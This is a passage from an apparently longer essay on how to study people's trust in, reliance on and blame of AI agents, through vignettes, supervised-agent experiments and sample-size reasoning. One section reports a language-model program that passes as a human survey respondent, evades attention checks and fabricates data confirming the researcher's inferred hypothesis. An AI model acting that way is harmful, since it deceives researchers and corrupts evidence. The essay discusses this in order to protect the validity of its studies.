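The Swiss test was hard in that the survey took place more than ten years after the last referendums and people had a reason to hide their prejudices. But it was also unusually favourable to vignettes, because the real voters had also judged written descriptions, and the researchers could give respondents the same facts. Casting a single vote also had almost no downside for the voter.

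Supervising an agent is different because Dana's view of it comes from experience and her mistakes cost money. The Swiss result is better evidence about decisions people make from a description, such as whether to buy the agent or, after reading an incident report, whether Dana was at fault. It is weak evidence of how carefully she will read prompts in her third week.

### Stated trust and observed reliance

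When researchers measure stated trust and reliance in the same people, the link is usually weak, even though these people have used the agent and might therefore give better answers than people who have only read about one. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed such studies of automation and found that the average correlation across people was "quite low", so people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

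Newer experiments with AI also found only weak to moderate links between what people report and what they do. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), trust in an AI's competence only weakly predicted reliance on it (standardised coefficient 0.21, p = .04). In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, how much people said they relied on the AI correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its advice. At that correlation, someone who scores above the median on one measure has about a 64% chance of scoring above it on the other, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

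In that second result, the overall correlation was 0.425, but the correlation was negative within each of the three versions of the experiment (−0.35, −0.35 and −0.17, the last not significant). Differences between the versions could produce this pattern only if they accounted for more than half of the variation in what people said and did, which is a lot for a change of explanation. A scoring inconsistency could also produce it, so the 0.425 is not strong evidence that stated reliance predicts behaviour.

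The link is weak partly because reliance depends on more than trust. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because social barriers put them off asking the experts. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, lists the automation's accuracy, the difficulty of the task and prior experience among the influences on dependence. Someone who reads about Dana's agent has no experience with it and does not feel how hard the invoices are to check.

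Trust ratings predict behaviour better when they are recent and concern the task at hand. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), doctors diagnosed 30 described patients with a simulated AI's help. After each case, they learned the right diagnosis and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. After a high rating, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses on the next case, compared with 8% after lower ratings. After a low rating, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% after higher ratings. By contrast, the paper cites earlier work in which people's general tendency to trust did not predict their reliance.

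These figures don't prove that trust caused the reliance, because nobody assigned trust levels at random and doctors who trusted the AI more may have been less sure of their own diagnoses. Still, the figures suggest how the weak correlations and this strong one can both be right. Dana might rate the agent 8 and a colleague 6 only because Dana is generous with ratings. But if Dana's own rating falls from 8 to 4 after a forged invoice, the drop probably helps researchers predict her next click.

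This counts against using vignettes to measure trust, because a reader can only report a general expectation. Researchers may still need to ask people about their trust, since Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer it from behaviour alone and could not reliably identify the moments when it was high or low.

Yan compared people's earlier preferences with what later happened in the simulated day. The two agreed about 75% of the time among participants who decided on every action, and 74% of the time among those with automated review. We can't tell from these percentages how well vignettes predict behaviour, partly because the automated review system settled some of the outcomes itself. Many participants had also answered "ask me first", which doesn't predict whether they will approve. Yan asked about only two examples in each category. For spending, sending and deleting, only one example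 was part of what the user had asked for, and for private information, neither was. In the group that wrote rules, the two answers differed in 66 of 140 cases, so neither answer alone would have represented the person's view of the category.

### Liking an agent and following it

Ratings can also suggest the opposite of how people behave. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by Sidney Scott-Sharoni in which people rated humanlike agents more highly but were less influenced by them.

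In the first, participants answered trivia questions, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed their answers. In the second, an AI with a voice advised participants on moral problems, such as what to do when a restaurant undercharges. Participants liked the humanlike agent better but followed the robotic one's advice more. The third was a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player can cooperate or take advantage of the other. Participants became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent but not with a robotic one. In the fourth, a driving simulation, participants did not consistently obey either agent.

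Scott-Sharoni attributes the gap to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. This explains the prisoner's dilemma results less well, because participants may simply have punished a humanlike partner for behaving badly. Georgia Tech gives no sample or effect sizes, so it is hard to know how large the gap was.

In another quiz experiment, by contrast, Schreuter found that people changed their answers more often for an assistant with a human voice than for one that used text. But the two assistants differed both in whether they spoke and in how human they seemed, so this result doesn't directly contradict Scott-Sharoni's.

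Liking an agent is also different from trusting it, and following an agent less is an improvement if its advice is bad. The experiments are a narrower warning against assuming that people will follow the agent they prefer. Suppose the developer tests two voices for the alert that an invoice has a new account number, and customers prefer the friendlier one. If Scott-Sharoni's pattern holds, more customers will ignore the alert in that voice than in the other.

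### Problems that affect both methods

Watching people use an agent avoids some of the weaknesses of vignettes, but participants can still guess what the study is about. Someone reading a vignette can then change her rating to please the researcher, with no consequences for herself. A participant using an agent may check invoices more carefully than she would at work if she suspects a security test. Anthropic's testers knew they were in an evaluation, although most still approved the dangerous command. Researchers can ask participants at the end what they thought the study was testing, and see whether the result changes when they leave out those who guessed.

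Hindsight may also lead readers who know that the invoice was a forgery to think that Dana should have noticed. To measure this, researchers could end the story for half the readers when Dana clicks "allow" and ask how likely it is that something is wrong with the payment. The other half would learn about the forgery and say how likely a problem should have seemed to her at the time. If the averages are 10% and 40%, hindsight accounts for 30 percentage points. Hindsight also affects trust ratings in experiments with a working agent, so researchers need to collect them before revealing the outcome.

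A study meant to predict whom Dana's manager will blame should include the outcome, because the manager will know it too. Hindsight is a flaw when the question is whether Dana made a reasonable decision, so a study of that should omit the outcome.

The sample matters at least as much as the format. The Zurich students and staff used the same format as one of the main survey groups, but they penalised German and Austrian applicants by 8 to 10 points and did not penalise Turkish and Yugoslavian applicants. A researcher who had surveyed only the university would have missed the main discrimination in the real votes. The 20 computer science students who used OpenClaw and the 30 people in Oh and colleagues' study, all familiar with AI models, may be similarly poor guides to how bookkeepers behave, and replacing a vignette with a working agent would not fix that.

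Results also go out of date as agents make fewer or different mistakes and people's expectations of them change. Scripting an agent to make one mistake in 100 deals with the changes in agents' mistakes, since researchers can still study how people treat an agent with that error rate after newer models arrive. But participants still bring their current beliefs about AI to the study. Repeating the same vignettes and scripted task with new participants each year would show how quickly the answers change.

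### When language models answer the questions

Researchers running online studies now also have to make sure that their participants are people. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that uses a language model to fill in surveys by itself. It adopts an age, income and education, keeps track of its earlier answers, and imitates human mouse movements and typing mistakes. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks.

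The program could also read a vignette and answer questions about its details, so the factual checks in the office study would not exclude it. Westwood found that it could also infer the researcher's hypothesis and produce data that confirmed it. Suppose the prompt has no effect on how much real readers blame Dana, but 5% of responses come from programs that follow the inferred hypothesis and give her 40 points more. The measured difference would be 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. If 16% of responses came from such programs, the false effect would be 6.4 points, almost as large as the smallest difference that Nyilasy and colleagues found between working with an AI and with a colleague.

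There is little evidence yet that AI chatbots commonly answer online surveys. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a preprint in which a detection tool flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies. It flagged about 16% of 400 responses from Amazon Mechanical Turk, but these were of such poor quality that the researchers suspect they came from older, scripted bots. In a test, the tool identified all 125 surveys completed by AI systems and flagged none of the 124 completed by people.

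The survey company Prolific funded the preprint and built the tool. Retraction Watch quotes Westwood's objection that the company has a financial stake and that outsiders can't check the tool. The test also used only five AI systems, so it doesn't show how well the tool would catch a program built to evade it. For now, a study on a well-run panel is probably safe from large distortions, but the lead researcher says he wouldn't feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead.

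People who use AI for part of a survey are a more immediate concern. Westwood cites a 2024 study in which 34.3% of a Prolific sample said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. Researchers who ask participants to explain whom they blame may be reading a model's explanations. Experiments with a working agent are also vulnerable if they run in a web browser, but researchers can reduce this risk by recruiting staff through their employer or watching participants in person.

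Some researchers deliberately use simulated participants, asking a language model to answer as a person of a given age, income and political view. This would be the cheapest way to test a prompt. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, found that ChatGPT's average ratings of social and political groups were close to those in a large American survey. But its answers varied less than real people's, and the relationships between people's characteristics and their answers often differed significantly from those in the survey.

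Westwood's program generated personas that varied too little to resemble a real population, although he was only trying to make each one believable. None of the personas under 30 owned a home. Those aged 35 to 44 reported an average of 2.05 children, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.98 to 2.12. If about 50 of the 300 personas were in that age group, the standard deviation was only about 0.25, so nearly all of them must have had exactly two children. A blame study that used personas this uniform could miss the most important disagreements, such as the views of a minority who think a machine can't be responsible for anything.

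Matching people's average answer to a familiar question is the easiest test for a language model that simulates survey participants. Verasight, a company that surveys real people, separately checks whether models match subgroups and individuals, and how they do on questions outside their training data. Questions about an agent with a new safety measure are in that last category, because nobody has yet used one and written about it. Simulated participants also don't get bored after forty prompts unless the researcher tells them to, and then the result depends on what the researcher assumed about boredom. Models are more useful for finding confusing sentences in a vignette before real people read it.

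### Asking and observing the same people

To find out whether vignettes predict behaviour with real agents, researchers need to give the same people both a vignette and a controlled experiment, using the same safety measure in each. Suppose the developer wants to compare a plain approval prompt with one that shows the supplier's old and new account numbers side by side. The researchers recruit people who handle invoices and randomly assign each to one prompt.

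Participants first read a vignette about Dana that includes their prompt. They say how many of ten forged invoices they would approve in her place, how many of the agent's next 100 payments they expect to be right, and how much they blame Dana, the agent and the developer for a loss. A week later, they supervise the agent themselves through 200 payments, ten of them forged, spread over several sessions. The researchers tell them that the agent is replaying recorded proposals. Participants lose part of a bonus for each forgery that gets through and each genuine payment they refuse. An extra group skips the vignette so that the researchers can test whether answering it makes people more careful.

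The made-up figures below give the share of forged invoices that participants approve.

| | Plain prompt | Both account numbers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they predict after the vignette | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| What they do, if the vignette is useful | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| What they do, if the vignette misleads | 50% | 48% | 2 points |

In the middle row, people greatly overestimate how careful they will be, but the developer would still choose the right prompt. The best Swiss format performed this way. In the last row, a developer relying on the vignette would have built a feature that does almost nothing. A prompt that looks better in the vignette but performs worse in use would be even stronger evidence against the method.

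If the correlation between each person's prediction and her own behaviour is near zero but the vignette correctly predicts the difference between the prompts, the developer can use vignettes to choose a prompt, but not to identify which customers will need more help. The researchers should also compare early and late sessions. If the vignette gets the difference right for the first 20 payments but not the last 20, it predicts first impressions but not habituation. The same participants would need to judge other incidents too, since a result about forged invoices may not hold for deleted folders.

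Showing that two effects agree takes more people than it might seem, because a small study that finds no significant gap between them may just be imprecise. Suppose the developer can accept an error of up to 10 points in the predicted difference, and the gap between what people predict and what they do has a standard deviation of 35 points. For an 80% chance of showing that the error is within that limit when the vignette is in fact exactly right, each prompt group needs:

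n = 2 × 2.93² × (35/10)² ≈ 210

The multiplier is 2.93 instead of the usual 2.80 because the study has to rule out errors in both directions. If the developer could tolerate an error of at most 5 points, each group would need about 840 people.

The researchers use the last forgery to measure blame. The forger has taken over the supplier's account, so the account number is the usual one and neither prompt reveals the problem. Nearly everyone will approve the forgery. Participants then learn what happened and rate how much they, the agent and the developer are to blame. The original vignette described the same kind of forgery, so the two sets of ratings can be compared. Afterwards, the researchers return the lost bonus and explain that nobody could have spotted the forgery. Other people read the log of a participant's session and rate the blame as outsiders.

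If those outsiders' ratings are close to the ones vignette readers gave Dana, a short vignette is enough to predict how managers or jurors will judge a user. If the participants who clicked "allow" blame themselves much less than the outsiders blame them, a vignette can't replace the experience of making the decision, even if it asks readers to imagine that they made the payment.
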